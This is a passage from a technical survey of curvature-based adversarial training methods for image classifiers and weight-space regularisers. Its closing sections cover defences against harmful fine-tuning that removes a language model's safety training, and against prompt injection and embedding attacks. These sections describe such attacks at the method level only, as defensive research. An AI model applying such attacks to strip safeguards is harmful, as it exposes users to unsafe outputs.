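Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed a direct penalty, CURE, short for curvature regularisation. They motivate it with a two-class model whose loss is quadratic near x. Let b be the amount by which the loss must rise before the prediction changes, and let ν be the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. A perturbation that changes the prediction must then have an ℓ2 length of at least

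(‖g‖/ν)·( √(1 + 2νb/‖g‖²) − 1 )

For ‖g‖ = 1 and b = 0.69, this distance is 0.69 when ν is close to zero and 0.22 when ν is 20. The bound is exact if the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between these two directions was 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning. For two random directions it would be about 0.02.

Averaging ‖Hz‖² over random directions z would penalise every eigenvalue. But only a few eigenvalues are large, so most random directions would reveal little. CURE instead measures one direction that is likely to be highly curved, z = sign(g)/‖sign(g)‖₂, and minimises

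ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Using the gradient itself as the direction gave almost identical results.

This loss has no term for the size of the gradient, and a steep linear loss would have no curvature at all. Cross-entropy closes that loophole because it can't be negative. If the curvature stays below ν, moving a distance ‖g‖/ν downhill lowers the loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2ν), and the loss cannot fall by more than its clean value. Therefore

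‖g‖ ≤ √(2νℓ(x))

If the clean loss is 0.1 and the curvature is at most 1, the gradient norm is at most 0.45. A model that fits an image well and has low curvature over this distance must also have a small gradient at that image.

CURE starts from an ordinary network and fine-tunes it for 20 epochs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count two backward passes for the penalty, against about ten for a strong attack. But the penalty contains gradients, so training also needs double backpropagation, which brings an update to roughly eight passes, the same as PGD-3.

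They raise h to 1.5 over the first five epochs. The paper puts pixel values on a 0–255 scale, where this step would move each pixel by only 0.03 levels. That is hard to reconcile with their aim of measuring larger-scale changes. On a 0–1 scale, the same step would move each pixel by about 7/255, nearly the attack radius.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
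|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD-20 | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, clean images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, PGD-20 | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

In their abstract, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe this robustness as on par with adversarial training, although the gaps are 7.4 and 4.4 percentage points. They suggest that higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings might explain the gaps. On SVHN at 12/255, CURE reached 28.4% under PGD-10, compared with 33% for the adversarially trained network they cite.

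To check for gradient masking, they ran PGD with 100 steps, which lowered the wide network's accuracy only to 41.1%. SPSA, a gradient-free attack, was weaker and left accuracy at 44.5%, as one would expect if the gradients were informative. These are good signs, but the tests predate AutoAttack.

### Searching for the worst departure from linearity

CURE assumes that the gradient leads to the most curved part of the loss. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) drops this assumption and searches the ball for the point where the linear approximation fails most:

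γ = max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of | ℓ(x + v) − ℓ(x) − g·v |

If δ is the perturbation that attains this maximum, local linearity regularisation minimises

ℓ(x) + λγ + μ|g·δ|

The motivation is that no perturbation in the ball can raise the loss by more than ε‖g‖\* + γ. γ includes deviations below the linear approximation, which Finlay and Oberman's ω excludes. The two quadratic examples, with c = 20 and c = −20, both have γ = 0.1, but ω is zero for c = −20.

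The search for δ takes gradient steps, much as PGD does, so this method still requires the inner maximisation. It saves computation only because it needs far fewer steps than adversarial training to be effective. The training loss also contains g, so training again requires double backpropagation.

*SOAR* (2020) keeps the aim of maximising the loss but replaces the loss with its second-order expansion at the clean input:

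max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of [ g·v + ½vᵀHv ]

It solves this problem approximately and trains on the result. Networks trained this way resisted the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks in the original tests, but the paper's conclusion describes their vulnerability to AutoAttack as the most prominent open problem. It also says better expansion points are needed so that gradient masking does not affect the regulariser.

Masking can make a second-order expansion fail just as it makes a gradient penalty fail. In the earlier example where a two-class model's scores grow a hundredfold, the cross-entropy gradient and Hessian at x both vanish because they contain the tiny probability of the wrong class as a factor. The expansion then predicts no rise in the loss anywhere in the ball, although the true loss can rise by 500.

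### GradAlign and ELLE

GradAlign and ELLE add a penalty to one-step training to prevent catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion designed GradAlign, which compares the gradient at the clean input with the gradient at a random point in the ball and penalises

1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) )

where each component of η is uniform between −ε and ε. The cosine ignores the lengths of the two gradients. A network therefore can't lower the penalty just by making all its gradients smaller, as it could with CURE. Like the constant K in the fixed-point condition, the cosine depends on the curvature relative to the gradient. GradAlign does require double backpropagation, which makes it much slower than plain FGSM training.

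Abad Rocamora and colleagues proposed ELLE (efficient local linearity enforcement) in 2024 to avoid that expense. ELLE draws two random points a and b in the ball and a point between them, m = (1 − t)a + tb, with t uniform between 0 and 1. The penalty is

[ L(m) − (1 − t)L(a) − tL(b) ]²

The bracket is zero for a linear loss and equals −½t(1 − t)(b − a)ᵀH(b − a) for a quadratic loss, so ELLE measures curvature from three loss values. Training with ELLE needs only first derivatives with respect to the weights.

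The hump from the discussion of catastrophic overfitting is a useful test of all these penalties. The loss rises by a·v(1 − v/ε), with ε = 0.1, and one-step training cannot detect the hump's height.

| Quantity | a = 1 | a = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest rise in the loss | 0.025 | 2.5 |
| Rise at the end of the FGSM step | 0 | 0 |
| Change in gradient over the step, as in CURE with h = 0.1 | 2 | 200 |
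| Worst departure from linearity, γ | 0.1 | 10 |
| GradAlign penalty, on average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ELLE penalty, on average | 0.0004 | 3.6 |

Every penalty is positive where the one-step attack finds nothing. GradAlign's penalty stays at 0.5 regardless of the hump's height, because the gradient reverses over the same quarter of the ball. Training can only reduce this penalty by straightening the loss or moving the point where the slope turns negative.

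The random directions are a weakness in high dimensions. If all the curvature of the loss for a CIFAR-10 image lies along the FGSM direction, the quadratic form (b − a)ᵀH(b − a) averages only about 1/4,600 of its value over a full FGSM step. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a healthy network the curvature is lower along random directions than along the attack direction. The difference disappears during a collapse, which suggests that the curvature is by then high in almost every direction. This may be why random directions work as well as they do.

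### Epsilon overfitting

Teymourian and colleagues examined collapsed networks by varying the length of the FGSM step at test time. A network trained with FGSM at 8/255 had low accuracy at some steps, such as 2/255, and high at others, such as 6/255. The pattern continued in the opposite direction, with high accuracy at −2/255 and low at −6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting because the network has fitted the step length used in training.

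The table compares an FGSM-trained network with one trained by their own method, SORA (second-order adaptive training), on CIFAR-10.

| Test radius | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | SORA, under FGSM | SORA, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 69.41% | 68.97% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 63.95% | 62.72% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 51.78% | 43.97% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.40% | 28.45% |
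| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 32.92% | 14.17% |

For the collapsed network, a step of 3/255 was far more damaging than one of 5/255, as would happen if the loss rose and then fell a short way from the clean image. Training with a larger radius moved the peak in FGSM accuracy to longer steps, and a smaller radius made it sharper. Similar peaks appeared on other datasets.

Kim, Lee and Lee had already plotted such humps along the FGSM direction, so Teymourian and colleagues mainly add the systematic measurement and the explanation. They argue that when the attack uses a fixed step that varies little in length or direction, the network can learn to lower the loss where the attack lands and nowhere else. This would explain the success of N-FGSM, whose noise spreads out the end points.

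### PertAlign: curvature from gradients already computed

A one-step method computes one input gradient to build the attack. When it later backpropagates from the perturbed image to update the weights, continuing the backward pass through the first layer gives a second input gradient at almost no extra cost. PertAlign is the cosine between the two:

PertAlign = cos( ∇L(x + η), ∇L(x + η + δ) )

where η is the random start and δ is the attack step. Training with it takes two forward and two backward passes, like FGSM.

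Write δ = αu, where α is the step size and u the direction, and let g and H be the gradient and Hessian at the starting point. For small α, Teymourian and colleagues prove that

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2)·( ‖(Hu)⊥‖/‖g‖ )²

where (Hu)⊥ is the part of Hu perpendicular to g. The proof is short. A step changes the gradient by about αHu. The part parallel to g changes only the gradient's length, which the cosine ignores, while the perpendicular part turns the gradient through an angle of about α‖(Hu)⊥‖/‖g‖. For a small angle, one minus the cosine is half its square.

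In the earlier worked case, g was (1, 0), the Hessian had 2 in both off-diagonal entries, and the step was 0.1 along the first axis. The formula gives 0.02. The gradient turns from (1, 0) to (1, 0.2), so the actual value of one minus the cosine is 0.0194. For an ℓ2 step of length ε, the formula's value is at most K²/8, where K is the constant from the fixed-point condition (0.4 in this case), so a small K guarantees good alignment.

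The converse fails, because curvature parallel to the gradient does not change PertAlign until the gradient reverses. In the quadratic with c = −20, a step of 0.04 reduces the slope from 1 to 0.2, but PertAlign stays at 1. At a step of 0.06, the slope is −0.2 and PertAlign drops to −1.

In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall at about batch 3,775, roughly 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. GradAlign's cosine began to fall and ELLE's penalty began to rise at the same batch as PertAlign, although Teymourian and colleagues say that PertAlign gives earlier warning than other measures. Two other measures, the share of abnormal adversarial examples and the divergence between clean and adversarial predictions, changed only after the accuracies had diverged. PertAlign's advantage over GradAlign and ELLE is that it needs no additional passes.

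Pan's comparison of the training attack with a PGD attack gave 200–300 batches of warning, but it requires running PGD. The runs differ too much to tell which signal appears earlier.

### SORA's adaptive step

SORA uses the second gradient to decide how far the next attack should go. Let p = sign(g). If the loss is quadratic along p, then

L(x + αp) = L(x) + α‖g‖₁ + ½α²·pᵀHp

If pᵀHp is negative, the loss peaks at α\* = −‖g‖₁/(pᵀHp). The second gradient, g′, supplies the unknown curvature through a finite difference:

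pᵀHp ≈ ( p·g′ − ‖g‖₁ )/α

Substituting this, with ρ = p·g′/‖g‖₁, gives

α\* = α/(1 − ρ)

The ratio ρ is the slope at the end of the step divided by the slope at the start. If ρ is 1 or more, the loss is rising at least as fast at the end as at the start, and SORA takes the longest step it allows. Unlike PertAlign, ρ falls as soon as the slope falls, so in the c = −20 example it is 0.2 at a step of 0.04.

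For a hump that returns to zero at 8/255, the slope at the end of the step is the negative of the slope at the start, so ρ = −1. The formula then gives α\* = 4/255, which is where the hump peaks.

The training program differs from this derivation in several ways:

1. It starts from a random point x + η, computes g there and takes its signs.
2. It draws a separate step for every pixel value, uniformly between 0 and α\*, and moves that far in the direction of the sign. It clips the result only to the valid pixel range, so the image can leave the ball.
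3. It updates the weights on this image and obtains g′ from the same backward pass.
4. It keeps a running average ρ̄, which gives each new ρ a weight of 0.05, and sets the step for the next batch to min( 2ε, 0.02/(1 − ρ̄) ).

The step for each batch thus depends on curvature measured on previous batches, with different images and slightly older weights. Measuring it on the current batch would take another pair of passes. Teymourian and colleagues justify the lag by noting that one update barely changes the weights and that all batches come from the same distribution.

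The running average makes the real delay longer than one batch. At ε = 8/255, the step falls below its cap of 16/255 only when ρ̄ is below 0.68. If ρ dropped suddenly from near 1 to 0, ρ̄ would take about eight batches to fall that far, which is well within a 50-batch warning. A single average for all images could still hide a problem that affects only some of them. In Pan's runs, some images failed well before the rest, and SORA has no separate step for them.

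Teymourian and colleagues fix the numerator at 0.02 for stability, but this also changes the result. In the hump example, SORA's formula gives 0.01, or about 2.6/255, instead of the correct 4/255. The formula no longer finds the maximum exactly, but it still shortens the step when the slope weakens or reverses.

On CIFAR-10, the step size stayed at its cap for nearly the whole run, so it barely adapted. At the cap, SORA closely resembles N-FGSM. In both methods, a pixel with a positive gradient shifts by between −ε and 3ε, with a mean of ε, but the shifts vary less in SORA. The average squared length of its perturbations is therefore smaller, at (5/3)dε² for d inputs compared with (7/3)dε² for N-FGSM.

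### How SORA compares

The methods perform differently on two less familiar datasets. PathMNIST contains small microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for an 18-layer ResNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 42.48% | 0.00% | 1.03% |
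| GradAlign | 42.49% | 20.67% | 0.77% |
| ELLE | 40.63% | 19.70% | 34.60% |
| N-FGSM | 43.95% | 21.75% | 1.90% |
| SORA | 43.83% | 21.56% | 35.54% |
| PGD-2 | 42.30% | 20.72% | 40.84% |
| PGD-10 | 46.15% | 22.88% | 50.70% |

On ImageNet-100, SORA reached 18.56% with a clean accuracy of 57.26%, and N-FGSM reached 15.52% with a clean accuracy of 49.38%. These figures come from a single run of each method, while those in the table are averages of three runs.

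GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-100 but not on PathMNIST, where even with its penalty raised up to fivefold, the best setting reached only 8.65% accuracy under PGD-10. ELLE worked on PathMNIST, but its penalty overflowed on wide networks. One such network, trained on CIFAR-100, finished with 0.67% accuracy under AutoAttack.

The gap of almost 34 points between SORA and N-FGSM on PathMNIST depends heavily on the settings. Teymourian and colleagues used N-FGSM's published settings for the main comparison but chose two of SORA's three settings partly on PathMNIST itself. Halving N-FGSM's step size raised its accuracy under PGD-10 on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08%, compared with 43.56% for SORA, but lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%. This supports their narrower point that N-FGSM needs different settings for different datasets, while SORA did well on both with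 the same settings.

SORA can be sensitive to its settings. Raising its numerator from 0.02 to 0.05 reduced its accuracy under PGD-10 on PathMNIST from 45.56% to 19.90%. With the numerator at 0.05, the step stays at its cap until ρ̄ falls to about 0.2, so the correction probably comes too late.

Teymourian and colleagues call SORA the only fast method that matches or beats the best results in every setting, but their tables contain exceptions. With a wide network on Tiny-ImageNet, N-FGSM reached 16.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 14.31% for SORA, although SORA had higher clean accuracy. On PathMNIST with a different 18-layer network, ELLE averaged 39.88% and SORA 34.76%. In the PathMNIST column above, PGD-2 beat SORA by 5.3 points, but it used six passes per update and SORA used four.

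An ablation on PathMNIST removed one component of SORA at a time:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SORA | 84.69% | 57.51% | 45.56% |
| One step size for all pixels | 85.67% | 58.89% | 45.35% |
| Step size clamped | 86.82% | 52.02% | 34.08% |
| No adaptive step | 89.93% | 28.30% | 17.23% |

The adaptive step accounts for 28 points of robust accuracy. Random sampling for each pixel accounts for 0.2, far less than the variation between runs. According to the epsilon-overfitting explanation, varied perturbations are crucial, but here adjusting the step to the curvature mattered much more than randomising it. The random start stayed in place throughout, so it may already have supplied enough variety.

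### Is one direction enough?

Low curvature along the attack direction does not guarantee that the attack finds the worst perturbation. For example, a perturbation (v₁, v₂) within an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 might raise the loss by v₁ + 500v₂². The gradient at the clean input is (1, 0), so FGSM changes only v₁. The gradient is constant along that path, so CURE's gradient difference is zero and PertAlign measured from the clean input equals 1. Yet FGSM raises the loss by only 0.1, and the perturbation (0.1, 0.1) raises it by 5.1.

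A random start solves this case. At v₂ = 0.05 the gradient is (1, 50), so the attack also moves along the second input and climbs the steep side. GradAlign's random second point would reveal the same curvature. In thousands of dimensions, random points are good at detecting curvature spread over many directions but tend to miss curvature confined to a few. The gradient direction detects only curvature that affects the attack's path.

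In practice, reducing curvature in one direction seems to reduce it in others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the size of the whole Hessian from 100 random directions during CURE training. The estimate fell steadily, even though the penalty used only one direction per image. The final eigenvalues resembled those of an adversarially trained network. These measurements were taken around data points, so they do not show whether the curvature stays low out to the edge of the ball.

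A guarantee needs the curvature throughout the ball. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, extend Hein and Andriushchenko's margin guarantee in this way. For two classes, let m be the margin at x, s the dual norm of the margin's gradient at x, and B(R) the largest size of the margin's Hessian within a radius R. Any perturbation that changes the prediction has size at least

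max over R of min( R, m/(s + ½R·B(R)) )

The term ½R·B(R) accounts for how much the slope can steepen as the input moves away from x. Computing B(R) would require searching over both positions in the ball and directions to find the greatest curvature. Mustafa and colleagues search over directions, using ten steps with exact Hessian–vector products for each rival class. Instead of searching over positions, they assume that the Hessian at x is about as large as any in the ball, which holds if the margin is nearly quadratic.

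Their preliminary results support using curvature, though not that specific assumption. They attacked each network with two versions of PGD, using 50 steps and ten restarts. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, adding the Hessian term gave more robustness than penalising the gradient alone, but less than adversarial training up to a perturbation size of 4. On MNIST, all three methods worked well up to that size, and beyond it the Hessian penalty did better than the gradient penalty.

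The assumption failed for Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' gradient-penalised ImageNet network, whose curvature was low at clean images but rose sharply a short distance away.

A longer finite difference helps, but it still compares gradients at only two points. Suppose the loss rises by v + ½(1 − cos(20πv)) over a distance v. Its slope is 1 at both v = 0 and v = 0.1, so a gradient difference with h = 0.1 gives a curvature of zero, even though the loss has risen by 1.05 at v = 0.05. Training with a fixed h could in principle produce such a loss, much as training with a fixed FGSM step produces a hump, and varying h would make this harder. Local linearity regularisation would detect the rise if its search reached the middle of the interval, but each search step requires another input gradient.

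## Weight perturbations and language models

The inner maximisation has the same form when the perturbation changes a model's weights instead of its input, and the same surrogates apply. Researchers perturb the weights of image classifiers during training because networks whose loss stays low under small weight changes tend to do better on new data. They are not defending against an attacker, since nobody tampers with these weights at test time. For language models there can be a real attacker, who fine-tunes a model to remove its safety training.

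### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced a method known as SAM, which trains on

max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ)

Here L(θ) is the average loss on a batch of training examples, δ is a perturbation of the weights and ρ is its largest allowed size. The sharpness is this maximum minus L(θ). The same δ applies to the whole batch, whereas adversarial training uses a separate perturbation for each image.

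SAM linearises the loss, as one-step adversarial training does. With g now standing for the gradient with respect to the weights, each update works as follows:

1. Compute g at the current weights θ.
2. Move to θ + δ, where δ = ρg/‖g‖₂, and compute the gradient there.
3. Return to θ and apply the second gradient.

Each update therefore takes two gradients instead of the one in ordinary training. Because δ depends on θ, the exact derivative of L(θ + δ) has an additional term, which SAM drops. Foret and colleagues compared training with and without it. The two updates pointed in almost the same direction for the first half of training and diverged near the end. Dropping the term gave the lower test error, but it is still unclear why.

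SAM lowered a wide ResNet's test error from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100, although the networks trained without SAM could train for twice as many epochs. Foret and colleagues also tried several ascent steps instead of one. In the table, the estimated sharpness is the rise in training error found by the ascent at the end of training.

| Ascent steps | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-10 sharpness | CIFAR-100 test error | CIFAR-100 sharpness |
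|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.77% | 0.17 | 16.72% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2.76% | 0.82 | 16.59% | 1.83 |
| 3 | 2.73% | 1.49 | 16.62% | 2.36 |
| 5 | 2.77% | 2.26 | 16.60% | 2.82 |

On CIFAR-10, five steps found about 13 times as much sharpness as one, but test error did not change. Extra steps helped slightly on CIFAR-100. For most of training, one step found a perturbation nearly as bad as several steps did, and it fell behind only near convergence. An image classifier whose training attack became this weak could lose its robustness. SAM can tolerate the error because it aims for accuracy on new data, and no attacker searches for the perturbations it misses.

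### The largest gradient norm in a ball of weights

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Norm Aware Minimization Seeks First-Order Flatness and Improves Generalization*, penalise the weight-space counterpart of the worst-case gradient norm G. They define first-order flatness as

R(θ) = ρ · max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ of ‖∇L(θ + δ)‖₂

Despite the name, a lower value means a flatter loss. The same mean-value argument as for inputs shows that R is an upper bound on SAM's sharpness.

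At a minimum where the loss is exactly quadratic, R gives no information beyond the sharpness. If ν is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the sharpness is ½νρ² and R is νρ², so R is always twice the sharpness. This ratio is no longer fixed when the loss oscillates inside the ball. Suppose the loss rises by 0.05(1 − cos(kδ)) at distance δ along one direction, with ρ = 0.1. Increasing k from 100 to 1,000 leaves the sharpness at 0.1 but raises the steepest slope from 5 to 50, and R from 0.5 to 5.

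To see whether real networks have such ripples, Zhang and colleagues moved the weights of SAM-trained networks in random directions. They found more than one local minimum within a distance of 0.1 along most directions. This supports measuring the slope of the loss as well as its height, but they acknowledge that theory has yet to explain whether a stronger measure of flatness is better for generalisation.

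Their training method, GAM, approximates the maximum with a single ascent step on the gradient norm. The direction of the step is

f = ∇‖g‖₂ = Hg/‖g‖₂

where H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights. GAM moves a distance ρ along f, computes the gradient of the gradient norm there, and adds a multiple of it to the ordinary update. Each of these calculations needs a Hessian–vector product.

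Near a quadratic minimum, this step resembles one iteration of the power method, so it can come close to the maximum. It can also fall well short if the initial displacement of the weights is mostly along less curved directions.

The table gives results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100.

| Training | Test accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.32% | 2,609 |
| SAM | 79.27% | 1,318 |
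| GAM at every update | 79.53% | 655 |
| GAM at one update in ten | 79.42% | 1,955 |
| SAM, with GAM at every update | 80.45% | 628 |
| SAM, with GAM at one update in ten | 80.44% | 1,172 |

Applying GAM at every update quadruples training time. Nearly all of the benefit remains when GAM is applied at one update in ten with a stronger penalty, which makes training only a third longer.

GAM with ρ = 0 penalises the gradient norm only at the current weights, which corresponds to a clean-input penalty on images. Zhang and colleagues compared this with full GAM on CIFAR-100, using four networks and four kinds of data augmentation. Full GAM was more accurate in all 16 cases, by 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points. In weight space, looking for a larger gradient nearby therefore worked better than penalising the local one.

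They also describe a version without second derivatives, which replaces each Hessian–vector product with a difference of two gradients. It needs four gradients per update, so by pass count it is still four times as expensive as ordinary training, matching the slowdown measured above. Two of the gradients enter the update with a negative sign, which can harm convergence, so this version removes the part of them that directly opposes the other two.

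### Finite differences in weight space

Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, study the simpler penalty at the current weights, (λ/2)‖g‖₂². Its derivative is λHg. They compare double backpropagation with two finite differences of step h:

- forward: [ ∇L(θ + hg) − ∇L(θ) ]/h
- backward: [ ∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ − hg) ]/h

Finite differences save more computation here than they do for inputs. Ordinary training already computes g, which gives both the step direction and one of the two gradients to be subtracted, so only one extra gradient is needed. For a network with L layers, Karakida and colleagues count about 6L matrix multiplications with finite differences and 9L with double backpropagation. In their timings for ResNets, the finite difference was more than twice as fast. It also needs less memory, because double backpropagation must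 keep the intermediate results of the first backward pass.

The table gives the best test accuracy that each method reached.

| Network and data | Forward | Backward | Double backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 71.2% | 70.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100, augmented data | 81.2% | 80.2% | 80.3% |

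The forward difference did best, usually with a fairly large step size, h, of around 0.1. Very small steps caused numerical instability. These results come from a grid search, which favours the finite-difference methods over the exact penalty because they had an additional setting, h, to tune. But the forward and backward versions used the same grid, so the search doesn't explain the difference between them.

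The step matters because a finite difference averages the curvature along its path. For the loss θ⁴ at θ = 1, the gradient is 4 and the exact value of Hg is 48. With h = 0.1, the forward difference is about 70 and the backward difference about 31. The forward difference steps uphill, where this loss is more curved, so it puts a heavier penalty on regions where the loss steepens. For a quadratic loss, the exact value and both differences are equal.

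Karakida and colleagues prove that this bias can help in a diagonal linear network, a simple model whose output is linear in its inputs but not in its weights. Many weight settings fit the training data perfectly, and a scale α determines which of them training selects. A small α gives a sparse solution, which relies on few inputs. With starting value α₀, training with the penalty behaves as if

α = α₀ · exp( −λ(c₀ + c₁h + c₂h²) )

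to first order in λ. The values c₀ and c₁ are never negative, so a small forward step lowers α further than the exact penalty does, while a backward step, for which h is negative, partly cancels the effect. In their experiments on data with a sparse solution, a larger forward step first improved test loss, as predicted. But c₂ was negative, so the benefit eventually reversed, and training diverged when the step became too large.

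When λ = h, the ordinary gradient cancels and the update becomes ∇L(θ + hg), which is SAM without its normalisation. DataGrad reduces to FGSM training in the same way. Ordinary networks performed best with λ close to h, but diagonal linear networks did not.

### Resisting harmful fine-tuning with one simulated step

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, but a small amount of further training on harmful examples can undo it. A defender who cannot control that later training has to make the model resistant beforehand. Let L₊ be the loss on examples of safe behaviour and L₋ the loss on examples of harmful behaviour. An attacker who fine-tunes the model lowers L₋.

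Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, use a device from Booster, a defence published in 2025. It simulates one step of the attack at each update:

1. Compute g₋, the gradient of L₋ at the current weights.
2. Move a distance h in the direction −g₋/‖g₋‖ and compute the gradient of L₋ there, g₋′.
3. Return to the original weights and update them with ∇L₊ + λ(g₋ − g₋′).

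For small h, the difference g₋ − g₋′ is h times the gradient of ‖g₋‖. The defence therefore penalises the gradient norm of the harmful loss through a backward finite difference, with strength λh. To first order, the simulated step lowers that loss by h‖g₋‖, so the penalty reduces how much the attacker's first step can lower it. The penalty does not directly limit the gradient after many steps, just as a clean-input penalty does not directly limit the gradient at the edge of the ball.

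Akram and colleagues combine this penalty with a one-step perturbation of the model's internal embeddings, taken from an earlier defence called Vaccine. Each update takes about four forward and backward passes, versus one of each in ordinary safety training. After fine-tuning on harmful data, Llama-2-7B refused 50% of harmful prompts with the Booster penalty alone, 30% with Vaccine alone and 20% with both. But the combination got the safest score from an automated content filter.

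These figures aren't reliable enough to rank the methods. Akram and colleagues used ten prompts and one run per method, and in a second run of the combination, the model refused 40%. They also didn't compare against an undefended model, so the experiment doesn't measure how much any defence helped.

### Simulating many steps

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) asks what happens when the simulated attack is much shorter than the real one. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) models the attack as gradient descent on L₋, with learning rate η and T_test steps. The defender would like to follow the gradient of the safe loss after the whole attack. Training instead uses the gradient from an attack of T_train steps and treats the resulting change in weights as constant. If T_train is at most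 T_test, the relative error is at most

η[ M₋T_test + M₊C(T_test − T_train) ] + terms in η² and higher powers

M₋ and M₊ bound the curvature of the two losses, and C bounds the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. The second term grows with the gap between training and test, because the weights keep moving during the steps the defender did not simulate. The first term remains even without a gap. It comes from ignoring how the attack's path depends on its starting weights. SAM drops a similar term.

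The accompanying defence, PATCHER, alternates between two stages. The first simulates 300 steps of harmful fine-tuning and records the total weight change, δ. The second makes 1,000 defensive updates that lower the average of L₊(θ) and L₊(θ + δ), with δ held constant. A second bound limits the error from reusing δ for k updates to η²M₋M₊T_train·k when the simulated and real attacks have the same length.

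Reuse makes the long attack practical. For every 1,000 defensive updates, PATCHER computes 2,000 defensive gradients and 300 attack gradients. That is 2.3 times as many gradients as ordinary safety training computes, and the measured time was 2.25 times as long. Booster computes three gradients at every update and took 3.32 times as long as ordinary training, although it simulates only one step.

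The table gives the share of harmful prompts from one benchmark that a model answered harmfully after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning. TAR is an earlier multi-step defence.

| Defence | Simulated steps | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 0 | 56.0% | 56.2% | 90.7% |
| Booster | 1 | 57.4% | 52.0% | 88.4% |
| TAR | 64 | 91.2% | 92.4% | 80.8% |
| PATCHER | 300 | 18.2% | 33.1% | 56.4% |

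Booster's penalty on the first step gave little or no protection against 2,000 steps. But the number of simulated steps doesn't explain the whole table, since TAR did worse than Booster on both Qwen models. TAR uses a different loss, and on those models it had only 250 defensive updates, compared with 15,000 for the others.

Varying the attack length within PATCHER gives cleaner evidence. The defence was weak with 50 simulated steps, improved quickly between 50 and 300, and gained less from further steps. The bound predicts the direction of this improvement but not its size, since moving from 50 steps to 300 reduces the gap by only 13%, from 1,950 steps to 1,700. The bound also assumes plain gradient descent and the same harmful data in training and at test, neither of which held in the experiments.

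Reusing each δ for more updates also increased the share of harmful answers on the same benchmark, from 8.8% for 200 updates to 11.0% for 500 and 18.2% for 1,000.

The size of the benefit also depends on which judge scores the answers. With the main judge, a language model, the average over three benchmarks was 51% with ordinary safety training and 21% with PATCHER. With four other language models as judges, the average was 14–22% without PATCHER and 10–17% with it, a reduction of roughly a quarter. A human checker agreed with 74–81% of the main judge's harmful verdicts, which gives that judge moderate support. The average was lower with PATCHER under all five judges, but it is much less certain that the reduction is large.

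The defence weakened when the attacker's training settings or loss differed from those in the simulation. It also helped against some attacks that change only the prompt. One automated prompt attack succeeded 15.0% of the time against this defence, compared with 53.5% after ordinary safety training and 47.0% after training with a few PGD steps on the model's internal activations.

### Perturbing token embeddings

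Prompt attacks change the input rather than the weights, but text consists of discrete tokens, which cannot change by a small amount. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that searching over tokens during training often takes too much computation. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues instead perturbed the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, so that a gradient search can work much as it does on images. MixAT, a 2025 method, adds some token-level attacks with a comparable running time.

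Recent work uses short multi-step searches. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) trains GPT-2 Small with ten PGD steps from a random start. Each token's embedding can move by 5–10% of the average embedding length. Because the loss also includes clean text, this takes about 12 times as many passes as ordinary training. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified attention model and also defines adversarial examples by a radius in embedding space.

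*SecPO* (2026), which studies prompt injection, gives reason for caution about relying on these searches. In prompt injection, text that a model is processing contains instructions for it to follow. For each training example, the search adjusts ten extra embeddings for five or ten steps to make the model more likely to obey the injected instruction. The model then trains to prefer the safe response. Across six configurations on Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeeded 2.2–7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed examples without the search.

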